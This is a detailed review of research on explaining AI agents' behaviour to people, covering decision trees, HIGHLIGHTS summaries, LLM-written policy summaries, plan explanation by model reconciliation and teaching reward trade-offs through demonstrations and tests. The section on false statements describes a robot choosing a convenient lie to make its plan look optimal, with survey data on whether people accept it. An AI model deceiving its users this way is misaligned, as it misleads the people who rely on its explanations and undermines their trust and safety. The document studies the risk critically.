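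Participants rated the explanations on a 30-item questionnaire scored from 30 to 210. Counterfactuals averaged 177, decision trees 164 and probability scores 145. The probability scores were rated significantly lower than every other type. But the eight groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, trust, speed or how often they accepted the agent's advice, right or wrong. The ratings from the group with no explanations averaged 158, more than the probability scores did, which suggests that the questionnaire partly measured a general impression of the agent.

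Silva and colleagues also found that individuals who rated the agent as more explainable tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.56) and were very slightly more accurate (0.15). The researchers conclude that explainability improves performance, but their data don't establish this. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the variation in accuracy, and it could arise because people who found the questions easy also found the explanations clear. Changing the explanation, which designers control, did not detectably change accuracy.

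The experiment gives less evidence about agents that act over time. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand instead of generating them from a working system. They also told participants that a different agent was advising on each question, so nobody could build up a mental model of one agent the way the greenhouse grower does over a season.

### Predicting the machine and deciding with it

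Tambwekar and Gombolay measured understanding by prediction, whereas Silva and colleagues measured people's own decisions. The choice of measure can change which explanation appears better, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question correctly 75% of the time. It explained its answers by showing either four plates it considered similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

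In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received the AI's advice with explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw both types.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
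| Making the decision: preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| Making the decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed between the two experiments. The prediction test, where the two explanations scored level, also missed the most important difference. When people made their own decisions, they were much more likely to accept a mistake with the ingredient list, even though they preferred and trusted it more. Each question had only two answers, so the last row implies over-reliance of 37% with similar plates and 52% with ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

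The researchers suggest that effort is the reason. A person who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, and participants found the ingredient lists more demanding. A person judging a plate of food can skip the explanation and accept the advice. The lists may also have made the AI seem more competent. The researchers didn't measure attention directly, but a small follow-up fits their account. In it, 11 people thought aloud while making their own decisions, and thinking aloud probably made them engage more. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task.

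Explanations helped overall. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's advice and 74% with advice and explanations. But someone who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 75%, so even with explanations, people did no better than the AI alone.

### Choosing which moments to show

For an agent whose policy is too complex for a tree or a paragraph, a common alternative is a policy summary, a small selection of behaviour meant to convey the rest. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a way to choose video clips for one automatically. The method uses the agent's action values, written Q. An action's value is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a state s is the gap between its best and worst actions:

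I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, gives these values to its four moves:

| State | Up | Down | Left | Right | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with no ghosts nearby | 300 | 295 | 290 | 298 | 300 − 290 = 10 |
| Junction with a ghost close on the right | 240 | 200 | 250 | 30 | 250 − 30 = 220 |

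The first state is better for the agent, but what the agent does there hardly matters. In the second, a wrong turn does great harm, so the summary includes that state. As the agent plays 50 games, HIGHLIGHTS keeps the five most important moments so far, each with the steps just before and after it, and replaces the least important one whenever a more important one occurs. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary, so the summary doesn't fill up with near-identical escapes.

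To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time, so that they knew which was best. They showed 40 people summaries of two agents at a time and paid a bonus for choosing the better player. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, so if 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, about 78% would with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game. These opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, the variant did better than the original when the two agents were close in skill.

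In these experiments, people mostly preferred the summaries that helped them perform better. They rated HIGHLIGHTS as more helpful than the simpler summaries, although the preference was significant only for the strongest agent. In the second experiment, they were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, even though they chose correctly more often. Amir and Amir suggest that this is because viewers of a short summary don't know what it left out.

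The importance formula has weaknesses too. If three moves are worth 250, 249 and 248 and the fourth is worth 30, the gap between the best and worst is large even though the agent has no difficult choice to make. This problem grows with the number of possible actions, since at least one is more likely to be very bad. The values are also the agent's own estimates. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous will give similar values to fleeing and staying put, so the summary may omit the moments that would show what it hasn't learned. The most important states may also be rare, so a summary showing five narrow escapes can give a poor idea of an ordinary game. Amir and Amir suggest that someone comparing two agents might learn more from states where they act differently. This approach also suits comparing an agent before and after a policy update.

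### Summaries written by a language model

In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model describe the pattern in an agent's behaviour, which viewers of a video must work out for themselves. Their main test used agents that had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. Software turned what the agent saw and did in 50 episodes into sentences, which GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2023, then summarised. It produced ten versions, and the researchers chose one that was moderately similar to the others, to avoid a text that was too general or too tied to particular episodes.

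Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) compared the summaries with their own. The model's texts covered about 81% of the points the students had made, and the students accepted about 82% of the model's points, with half credit for partial matches. Some rejected points may have been true, because the students had watched only about two minutes of video. But the published sample contains clear errors. It refers to 70 episodes when there were 50, probably because 70 was the maximum number of steps in an episode. It also describes the agent as having a limited range of vision, when this agent had the wide view and another agent in the same experiment had the limited one. The text is therefore wrong about the trait that best distinguishes the two agents.

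Admoni and colleagues then compared the texts with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, using data from 192 people. Participants first watched an agent for two minutes, then saw both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on every measure, and 75.5% considered it better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

In the second task, participants saw either a text or a video summary of an agent and had to choose which of three short clips showed that agent. Both groups did better than guessing, but they did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. This result doesn't support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that text may "surpass" video, though a study of this size could miss a moderate difference between the formats. For the short-sighted agent, participants who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

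Some participants said they preferred the text because it explained why the agent behaved that way. But the language model had only a log of observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were inferences from behaviour. Those inferences might be correct, but readers can accept a confident sentence about the agent's motives more easily than they can check it, whereas a video at least shows what the agent did.

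### When a rating can stand in for a test

Ratings are the right measure of whether people will use an explanation, which matters because an accurate tree doesn't help a grower who never opens it. Tambwekar and Gombolay took their questionnaire from research on why people adopt new technology. Ratings also help researchers find out what annoys people. They become a problem when researchers use them as evidence of understanding.

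One reason they may sometimes work is that people notice large differences in quality. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) reports two small user studies. In the first, 20 people used summaries of how a team of robots divided up its tasks. A new type of summary raised correct answers from 3.1 to 4.25 out of 6, but participants rated it significantly higher on only one of seven measures, completeness, even though the researchers had told them their scores before asking for ratings. In the second, 21 people used answers to questions such as "When do the robots do this task?" The new explanations improved accuracy by more than two standard deviations, a very large effect, and all seven ratings rose.

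*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also found that ratings vary with explanation quality, but weakly. The share of participants who agreed that they understood how the AI worked fell from 59% when explanations were fully correct to 40% when they were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct. Participants' ability to predict the AI declined more steeply. Designers can therefore probably use ratings to identify a very bad explanation, but ratings are much less reliable for choosing between two reasonable ones, which is the choice designers usually face. Researchers also can't tell from ratings alone how large the real difference is.

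Users can also give high ratings to misleading explanations. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations hid the bias as when they revealed it. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that ratings may depend on who the participants are and how the questions are worded, which makes results hard to reproduce.

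Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard for computed measures would suit ratings too. Researchers would first have to show that explanations with higher ratings also produce better performance when similar users do a similar task. Even a strong correlation across individuals wouldn't be enough, because it might mean only that able people are easily satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test scores.

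### What a prediction test leaves out

Prediction tests are better evidence of understanding, but Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants had the explanation available while they answered. They could start at the top of the tree, check each condition against the clip and read off the action. This shows that a tree is easy to consult, but not that people would remember the policy on the road, where they might have a second or two to react. A fairer test of their mental model would use new clips without the explanation.

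Predicting an action also differs from judging it, as the food experiments showed. A passenger may correctly predict that the car will change lanes without knowing that the change is dangerous.

Users may also need to know what an agent's behaviour is for. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly asked people to predict an agent's next action, although the agent learned to maximise its reward over a whole episode. It instead tested whether 100 people could identify which goal a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. Their confidence was only very weakly related to their accuracy. In the greenhouse, a grower might correctly predict that the robot will turn left at the end of the aisle but not know whether it is going to the charger or to the beds by the tap. She then couldn't predict what it would do if someone moved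 the charger.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* recommends matching the measure to the explanation's purpose, and focuses on two purposes, finding faults and working as a team. As Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge, testing people on realistic tasks of either kind costs more than giving them a questionnaire. This is part of the appeal of using language models as simulated participants.

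## Explaining a plan by correcting the user's model of the task

The experiments with decision trees and summaries gave everyone the same information about an agent, but what a person needs to hear depends on what she already believes. Suppose the greenhouse robot takes a long way round to bed 12. A grower who knows that pallets are blocking the short corridor needs no explanation, and one who doesn't only needs to be told about them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this idea into a method for choosing what to explain. They criticise earlier planning systems for explaining a plan only in terms of the system's own model, an approach they call a "soliloquy".

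### Two models of the same task

The method is for robots that work out a whole sequence of actions before they act. Such a robot has a planning model, M, made up of the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can take it), effects (facts it makes true or false) and a cost. A plan, π, is a sequence of actions, and its cost depends on the model:

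C(π, M) = the sum of the actions' costs if π reaches the goal in M, and infinity if it doesn't

C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M, and a plan is optimal in M if C(π, M) = C*(M).

The robot and the person each have a model of the task, Mᴿ and Mᴴ. The robot's plan π is optimal in Mᴿ, but it puzzles the person when its cost in her model is higher than that of the best plan there, C(π, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ). If she thinks the plan wouldn't work at all, its cost in Mᴴ is infinite.

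An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model. Each change brings that model closer to the robot's by adding a fact that is in the robot's model or removing one that isn't. If M′ is the person's model after the changes, the explanation is complete when C(π, M′) = C*(M′). A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with the fewest possible changes. Chakraborti and colleagues call this process "model reconciliation", although the two models can still differ afterwards as long as the plan is optimal in both.

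The definition requires the plan to be optimal, not just possible, because people who ask about a plan usually want to know why the robot chose it over another. Showing that the long route works would not answer a grower who thinks the short one works too.

### One fact out of three

Suppose the short corridor to bed 12 costs 5 and the long route costs 8. The grower believes the corridor is open, but the robot's model lists it as blocked. The grower also thinks the seedling room is unlocked and the spare battery is charged. The robot's model correctly lists the room as locked and the battery as flat, but the robot doesn't need either for this trip. The table shows how the grower's model changes when the robot corrects different facts.

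| Facts corrected | Cost of the robot's route | Cheapest route | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | No |
| Seedling room is locked | 8 | 5 | No |
| Spare battery is flat | 8 | 5 | No |
| Corridor is blocked | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| All three | 8 | 8 | Yes |

Only the fact about the corridor closes the gap of 3 between the robot's route and the lowest-cost one, so it is the minimally complete explanation. Full disclosure also explains the route, but the grower has to read three facts and work out which one matters, and she might not manage that in the few seconds she has for each bed.

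To find the shortest explanation automatically, the software searches through possible versions of the person's model:

1. It starts from the person's model with no changes.
2. It finds the cheapest plan in that model and checks whether the robot's plan costs the same.
3. If not, it generates new models, each with one more correction taken from the robot's model.
4. It checks these in order of the number of corrections, and stops at the first model in which the robot's plan is optimal.

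Among explanations of equal length, the software first tries corrections related to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects. The grower expects the robot to use the corridor, so the software would try the correction about the corridor before the one about the battery.

With three differences there are 2³ = 8 possible versions of the model, and with ten there are 1,024. The software has to solve a planning problem to check each one. Chakraborti and colleagues measured the search time on four block-stacking problems. As the number of differences rose from three to ten, the time rose from 2 to 48 seconds on the easiest problem and from 18 seconds to almost two hours on one of the hardest. They also tried a quicker check that doesn't compute the optimal plan. It usually gave explanations of the same length, but in two delivery problems it gave three facts where a complete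 explanation needed at least five, so those explanations must have been incomplete.

The method doesn't always shorten the explanation much. In the block-stacking and planetary-rover problems, which had ten differences each, minimally complete explanations needed only one to three facts. In the delivery problems, which had five differences, they needed four or all five. The researchers made the "human" models by randomly deleting parts of the robot's model, so these figures may not hold for the mistakes people actually make.

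### When a short explanation stops working

A minimally complete explanation leaves the user's other mistakes uncorrected, and one of them can cause problems later. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot that must tuck its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso automatically. The user knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block to another room. Telling the user that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan.

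Suppose the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so she now expects a separate crouching step, and the plan she had accepted looks wrong. The robot could prevent this by telling her at the start that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan then remains optimal in her model whatever she later learns about the remaining differences between her model and the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest explanation with this property minimally monotonic. It is never shorter than the minimally complete explanation, and it took far longer to compute in the block and rover problems. It suits someone who will work with the robot for months better than someone who needs one decision explained.

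There may also be several explanations of the same minimum length. The algorithm treats them as equally good, but users prefer some to others, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field. Designers can weight facts differently to reflect these preferences, but they first have to find out what they are.

### What people did with the explanations

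Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method with people in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. The setting was a search-and-rescue mission in a damaged building. The robot had an up-to-date map, while its human commander had an old one that didn't show which paths rubble had blocked or which new ones had opened.

In the first study, participants played the robot. They saw both maps and marked changes on the commander's map to explain 12 plans. The 12 people who could explain as they liked mostly disclosed every difference. Ten others, who were told to use as little information as possible, mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can find such explanations without an algorithm, but they don't necessarily choose them. The researchers suggest that people favoured full disclosure because the maps had few differences and nobody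 was short of time. Some participants also added written notes comparing the costs of different routes, which a list of map corrections doesn't include.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal on the same 12 maps. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The explanation was either minimally complete, a full list of differences, or a list of the differences that affected actions in the plan. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly, whichever type they received. Most also agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

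This evidence is weaker than it appears because, when the explanation was minimally complete or a full list, the correct answer was always that the plan was optimal. Someone who trusted the robot after any explanation would have scored well. The third type is more informative, because on some maps it showed only that the plan would work, not that it was the best. Participants generally judged those plans correctly too, which suggests that they were reading the explanations. The practical reason for computing minimal explanations is that they are supposed to be better than full ones, but the study doesn't show this.

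The robot can also avoid explaining by choosing a plan the person already expects. In the experiment, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 facts to explain. Plans that were optimal on the commander's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact to explain.

When the plan was optimal on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The theory predicts that they wouldn't be puzzled in these cases, because it assumes that people can work out the best plan from their model as well as a computer can. Some participants probably couldn't, or didn't want to risk losing points. Correcting a person's model won't help if she has trouble reasoning from it.

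### When nobody knows what the user believes

The researchers knew what the commanders believed because they had given them the maps. In a greenhouse, nobody has a list of the grower's beliefs about the robot. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati point out in their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) that the robot can't simply infer these beliefs by watching her work. Her behaviour shows how she understands her own task, which may differ from how she thinks the robot works. The difficulty of learning what the user believes is the most serious objection to model reconciliation, and researchers have answered it in several ways.

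One is to predict what surprises people without modelling the beliefs behind their surprise. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, did this for a warehouse robot that sometimes makes a detour to a docking station. The station charges the robot's battery, but it is also where the robot must take fragile boxes for inspection. People watched the robot after reading various messages about it, and marked each step as understandable or not. A decision tree learned from their answers to predict which steps would puzzle people who had read a given set of messages. The robot then chooses the set of messages with the lowest total:

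total = cost of the messages + α × number of steps still predicted to puzzle the user

Here α sets how much a puzzling step counts relative to a message. Suppose each message adds 1 to the total, α is 2, and the detour has three puzzling steps. Saying nothing gives a total of 6. If the message "fragile boxes need to be inspected at the station" removes all the puzzlement, the total is 1. Adding "this box is fragile" raises it to 2 without any benefit.

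The learned model also selected the inspection rule alone, predicting that it would be enough, apparently because people could infer that the box was fragile. The original method would have included both facts, since it doesn't account for what people can work out from the robot's behaviour.

The model's predictions scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests a model on answers it wasn't trained on. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how often people were puzzled. If most steps puzzled nobody, a model could score well by always predicting "understandable". The researchers recruited 45 people but excluded seven who found nothing puzzling in the first demonstration, and gave everyone the same introduction to the robot. The method assumes that new users resemble the people it learned from, so a model trained on novices might give an experienced grower explanations she doesn't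 need.

If a robot's designers know roughly where a user might be mistaken, the robot can look for one explanation that works for every possible user model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a rescue robot that is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models. The robot needs to check only the most permissive model, in which every uncertain fact makes the task easier, and the most restrictive, in which every uncertain fact makes it harder. If the plan is optimal in the permissive model, no possible user can think of a better one, and if it also works in the restrictive model, no possible user can think it will fail. The disadvantage is that some users hear things they already know. In the book's example, the commander already knows one of the three facts in the explanation.

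The robot can avoid this by asking the user what she knows. It might ask whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed, and if she does, it may have nothing left to explain. *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (2020) describes how to prepare such questions in advance, so that simple answers narrow down a set of possible user models. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), Dung and Son have the robot infer the user's model through a dialogue governed by rules. A robot could also test people on their understanding and update its user model from the results. All these methods take up some of the user's attention, which a short explanation is meant to save.

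People's answers may be uncertain too, and *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) represents this with probabilities. Suppose the grower may believe the corridor is open or blocked, and the seedling room locked or unlocked. That makes four possible models of her beliefs, each starting at 25%. If she says she is 90% sure the corridor is open, the two models with an open corridor rise to 45% each and the other two fall to 5% each. Her latest answer replaces the system's previous estimate for that belief. The method also adjusts, with settings for each person, for the tendency to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones.

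Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people to argue with an assistant about whether a fictional venue suited a company event, and kept data from 184 of them. They found that their method estimated people's views better than earlier methods based on argument. But participants chose each reply from three options and ranked only four possible viewpoints, which made their views much easier to estimate than what someone believes about a robot from ordinary conversation. The experiment measured how accurate the estimates were but did not test whether they led to better explanations.

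### False statements that reconcile the models

The search for an explanation considers only changes to the person's model that agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that without this rule, the robot could also choose statements it has recorded as false. Nothing else in the definition prevents this, because a false statement can also make the plan optimal in the person's model.

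The preference for short explanations can even lead the robot to lie. Suppose the grower knows of two shortcuts to bed 12, each blocked in a different place. A complete and true explanation of the robot's route needs two facts. But if both shortcuts pass through the east door, the robot could explain its route with the single false statement that the door is locked. A participant told such a lie in the 2018 experiment would have judged the plan optimal, and the researchers would have counted the answer as correct. The lie would cause harm later if the grower avoided the east door on her own trips.

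Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about a similar case. A teammate on an imagined rescue mission could explain a roundabout route truthfully by listing several piles of rubble, or more quickly by falsely claiming that a door was blocked. One group considered a person lying to a human teammate, another a robot lying to a human, and the third a person lying to a robot. All three groups leaned towards accepting the lie, with about 60% in favour when the listener was a robot. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, only the group asked about lying to a robot still leaned towards accepting it. Because the case was imagined and the lie was useful and harmless, these opinions don't show how people would react if a real robot misled them.

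Participants were more comfortable with the statement that two areas of the building were not connected, which was true but had played no part in planning the route. Only 15% objected when a person said this to a human teammate, and support was stronger when a robot said it. Rosenfeld and Richardson would call such a statement a justification.

According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, lying is harder to compute than telling the truth, because there are many more false changes to search through than true ones. This difficulty gives little protection against deception if designers limit the search to a few convenient lies. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that their learned model doesn't require messages to be true.

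An honest robot can still mislead people, because the rule compares explanations with the robot's model, not with the world. If the pallets are gone but the robot's map hasn't been updated, the robot will tell the grower that the corridor is blocked. In that case, the robot's model needs correcting rather than the grower's.

### Language models that estimate the difference

Some recent systems let the user make such corrections, and use language models to find where the user's model and the system's differ. In a workshop paper, *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), Moorman and colleagues argue that neither the person nor the robot is likely to start with a complete model. Their system uses a language model to interpret the conversation, so either side can correct the other.

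Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. It has no stored model of the user, but relies on what a question reveals. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently believes that there is a cup and that the robot should be able to pick it up. A language model identifies the action and the object in the question, and the system then checks up to four things:

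1. whether the robot has any record of that kind of object;
2. whether the action is in fact available, in which case there is nothing to explain;
3. whether the robot has detected the object in the scene;
4. whether the action is blocked by an unmet precondition, or is one the robot can't do at all.

The explanation comes from the first check that reveals a disagreement. If the robot replies that a drawer is already open, the user can answer that it is closed, and the system updates the robot's model.

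Besch and colleagues tested three parts of the system on 40 recorded situations, running each one three times. The system was always right about whether it had detected an object. It identified the unmet precondition in 79% of runs, and correctly suggested how to recover from failing to find an object in 78%. Some errors came from the robot's labels. Its kitchen cabinet was stored under the product name "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy on preconditions to 92%.

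These scores average the judgements of one author and the language model that ran the system. The two agreed closely, but neither was independent, and no one has yet tested whether the explanations help users. The system also handles an easier problem than the original method. It can explain why an action is unavailable, but not why a long plan is better than the alternatives.

A person may also have goals she hasn't mentioned. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from her current account and leaves her overdrawn. Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems to test whether language models could identify such hidden goals. In each problem, the model received the person's and the agent's descriptions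 of the task and the plan the person expected, but only some of the person's goals.

Even with all this information, the models often failed. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest in the experiment, identified exactly the right hidden goals in 56% of the planetary-rover problems it completed but only 15% of the satellite ones. None of the models asked a question first, but their instructions told them to name the goals and didn't invite questions. When the researchers told them to ask, accuracy improved greatly on some types of problem. Another language model, which had a complete list of the person's goals, answered their questions. A real customer might not realise she needed to mention the payment date. The models tested were also fairly small, so larger ones might do better.

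## A delivery agent that tests what the user has understood

Some model-reconciliation systems ask users what they believe, but people often can't put their beliefs about an agent into words. A user who says "it avoids mud" hasn't said how far the robot would detour to avoid it, and she may not know. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, built a system that tests the user's understanding instead. It shows her examples of an agent's behaviour, asks her to predict what the agent will do on a new map, and uses her mistakes to choose the next example.

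The main example is a delivery robot that carries a package across a small grid. The robot loses 1 point for each action and another 3 for crossing mud, and gains 3.5 for passing through a recharging station. The system is designed to teach the user these trade-offs well enough to predict the robot's route anywhere.

The robot could simply tell her the numbers. In an earlier paper, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) argue that people find it hard to work out behaviour from a list of numbers, especially when there are many of them or they measure something vague, such as how aggressively a car drives. They cite a study suggesting that people understand a policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. This supports giving both, but neither of their own experiments included a group that received the numbers.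 For mud, "one patch is as bad as three extra steps" might have worked quite well.

### Inferring the cost of mud from a detour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. It is the reverse of reinforcement learning, which starts with rewards and produces behaviour. Engineers usually use it to let machines learn what people want. Lee and colleagues instead use it to model how a person watching the robot infers what it is trying to achieve.

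Suppose one patch of mud lies on the robot's direct path, and the robot takes two extra actions to go round it. The penalty for crossing mud must be at least two actions, or the robot would have driven through. On a second map, going round would take four extra actions and the robot crosses the mud, so the penalty is at most four. The true penalty is three, but the user doesn't need the exact figure. A detour on a grid always adds an even number of actions, so anyone who puts the penalty between two and four will predict the route correctly whenever the choice involves a single patch.

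The system expresses each of these inferences as a constraint on the reward weights, w:

w · (μ_robot − μ_other) ≥ 0

Here μ_robot counts what happens on the robot's route (patches of mud crossed, recharges and actions), and μ_other counts the same things on an alternative route. Multiplying the difference by the weights gives the difference in reward, which can't be negative if the robot chose the better route. If the direct path on the first map takes six actions, the counts are:

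| Route | Mud | Recharges | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's detour | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Direct path | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Difference | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The constraint is therefore −w_mud + 2w_action ≥ 0. Since each action has a weight of −1, w_mud must be −2 or lower. The second map gives w_mud − 4w_action ≥ 0, so w_mud must be −4 or higher. Each constraint defines a half-space, which is all the possible weights on one side of a flat boundary. Multiplying every weight by ten would not change the robot's behaviour, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

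A demonstration informs the user only when she compares it with another route the robot could have taken, so the system needs to predict which alternatives she will think of. Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses alternatives that differ from the robot's route by one action and then continue as the robot would. Lee and colleagues point out that this can produce a route that avoids mud and later drives through it, which no sensible set of rewards would explain. They instead take a belief the user might hold, such as "mud is terrible", and compute the best route for a robot whose rewards match that belief. A user with that belief would expect the four-action detour on the second map, so seeing the robot cross the mud should change her mind.

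### A crowd of possible beliefs

The system can't observe the user's belief, so it keeps a large set of candidates, each a complete set of reward weights. This is a particle filter, a standard method for tracking something hidden. Each candidate, or particle, has a share of the total probability. After every demonstration and every wrong answer, the software updates the shares:

new share = old share × fit with the latest constraint, divided by the total for all candidates

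All candidates on the right side of the boundary fit equally well. On the wrong side, the fit falls exponentially with distance from the boundary. In the mud example, this distance reflects how much better the rejected route would have been if the candidate belief were true.

The table tracks four candidate beliefs about mud. For simplicity, we assume that each additional action of distance divides the fit by four.

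| Stage | Mud costs 0 | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 3 | Mud costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Robot takes a two-action detour | 3% | 11% | 43% | 43% |
| Robot refuses a four-action detour | 4% | 16% | 64% | 16% |
| User wrongly predicts a four-action detour | under 1% | under 1% | 50% | 50% |

According to the model, the user has probably understood after two demonstrations. Her wrong answer then makes it as likely that she still overestimates the cost of mud as that she has understood. The 2022 version of the system could not have made this correction, because it ruled out every belief that conflicted with a demonstration. It would have eliminated a cost of 5 after the second map, leaving the model no way to explain her answer. The newer software draws a fresh set of particles when one candidate gains too large a share, and resets the filter if the evidence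 conflicts badly with all of them.

The filter does not separately estimate how well the user understands what she sees. *PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) adds this estimate to a similar system, which tracks the user's belief in each of several candidate policies instead of reward weights. Suppose an example would raise her belief in the correct policy from 20% to 60% if she understood it. If the system puts the chance that she understood it at one half, it raises its estimate of her belief only to 40%. That chance starts at one half and then follows the share of quiz questions she has answered correctly.

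### Lesson, test and correction

Lee and colleagues group related constraints into lessons. The delivery robot's lessons compare mud with extra actions, then recharging with extra actions, and finally all three. Each lesson follows the same cycle:

1. The system shows demonstrations that each add one new constraint, such as a lower limit on the cost of mud and then an upper limit.
2. It gives the user a test, in which she has to draw the robot's route on a map that looks different and contains distracting clutter.
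3. If she is right, it moves on to the next lesson. If she is wrong, it shows her the correct route and works out which constraint she missed.
4. It shows a visually simple demonstration of that constraint, followed by another test.
5. If she is wrong again, it continues with tests and corrections until she answers correctly.

To choose an extra demonstration or test, the software samples a varied set of beliefs from the particle filter and works out which route each belief would lead the user to expect. The design draws on two ideas from education research: that examples should be slightly beyond what the learner already understands, and that people learn more when they spend part of their study time on tests (the testing effect).

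### What the tests added

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analysed data from 68 in each of three groups. The first group saw a fixed series of demonstrations. The second also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct route if they answered incorrectly. The third received the full cycle. All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests combined, 11 for the delivery task and 22 for a harder task in which the agent could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each move. The researchers told participants which features mattered but not how much, and used abstract shapes so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge of things like mud.

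Participants then predicted the agent's route on six new maps for each task. The researchers measured each participant's regret, the difference in reward between the agent's route and the predicted one. Someone who predicts a four-action detour where the agent would cross a patch of mud has a regret of 1, because the detour reduces the reward by 4 and the mud reduces it by 3. This measure penalises a near miss less than a serious misunderstanding.

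Average regret was 0.24 with the full cycle and 0.42 with fixed demonstrations, a significant reduction of 43%. The group with only tests and corrections averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either. The study therefore supports the full cycle but can't show how much the extra demonstrations and repeated tests contributed.

Most of the gain came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The overall averages imply a much smaller fall in the delivery task, from about 0.22 to 0.15. The skateboard's value depends on how far away it is and how much of the journey remains, so a user can know that riding uses fewer points per move and still misjudge whether the skateboard is worth fetching. For example, if riding cut the points used per move from 1 to 0.5, a detour that used 2 points would be worthwhile only if the agent then rode for more than four moves.

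Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups, although the full cycle had improved predictions. They did rate their understanding lower for the harder skateboard task than for the delivery task (3.34 against 3.90 out of 5). In the skateboard task, the group given only tests and corrections found the teaching less usable than the group given no tests did, and several of its members wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning that you're wrong without getting further help is frustrating.

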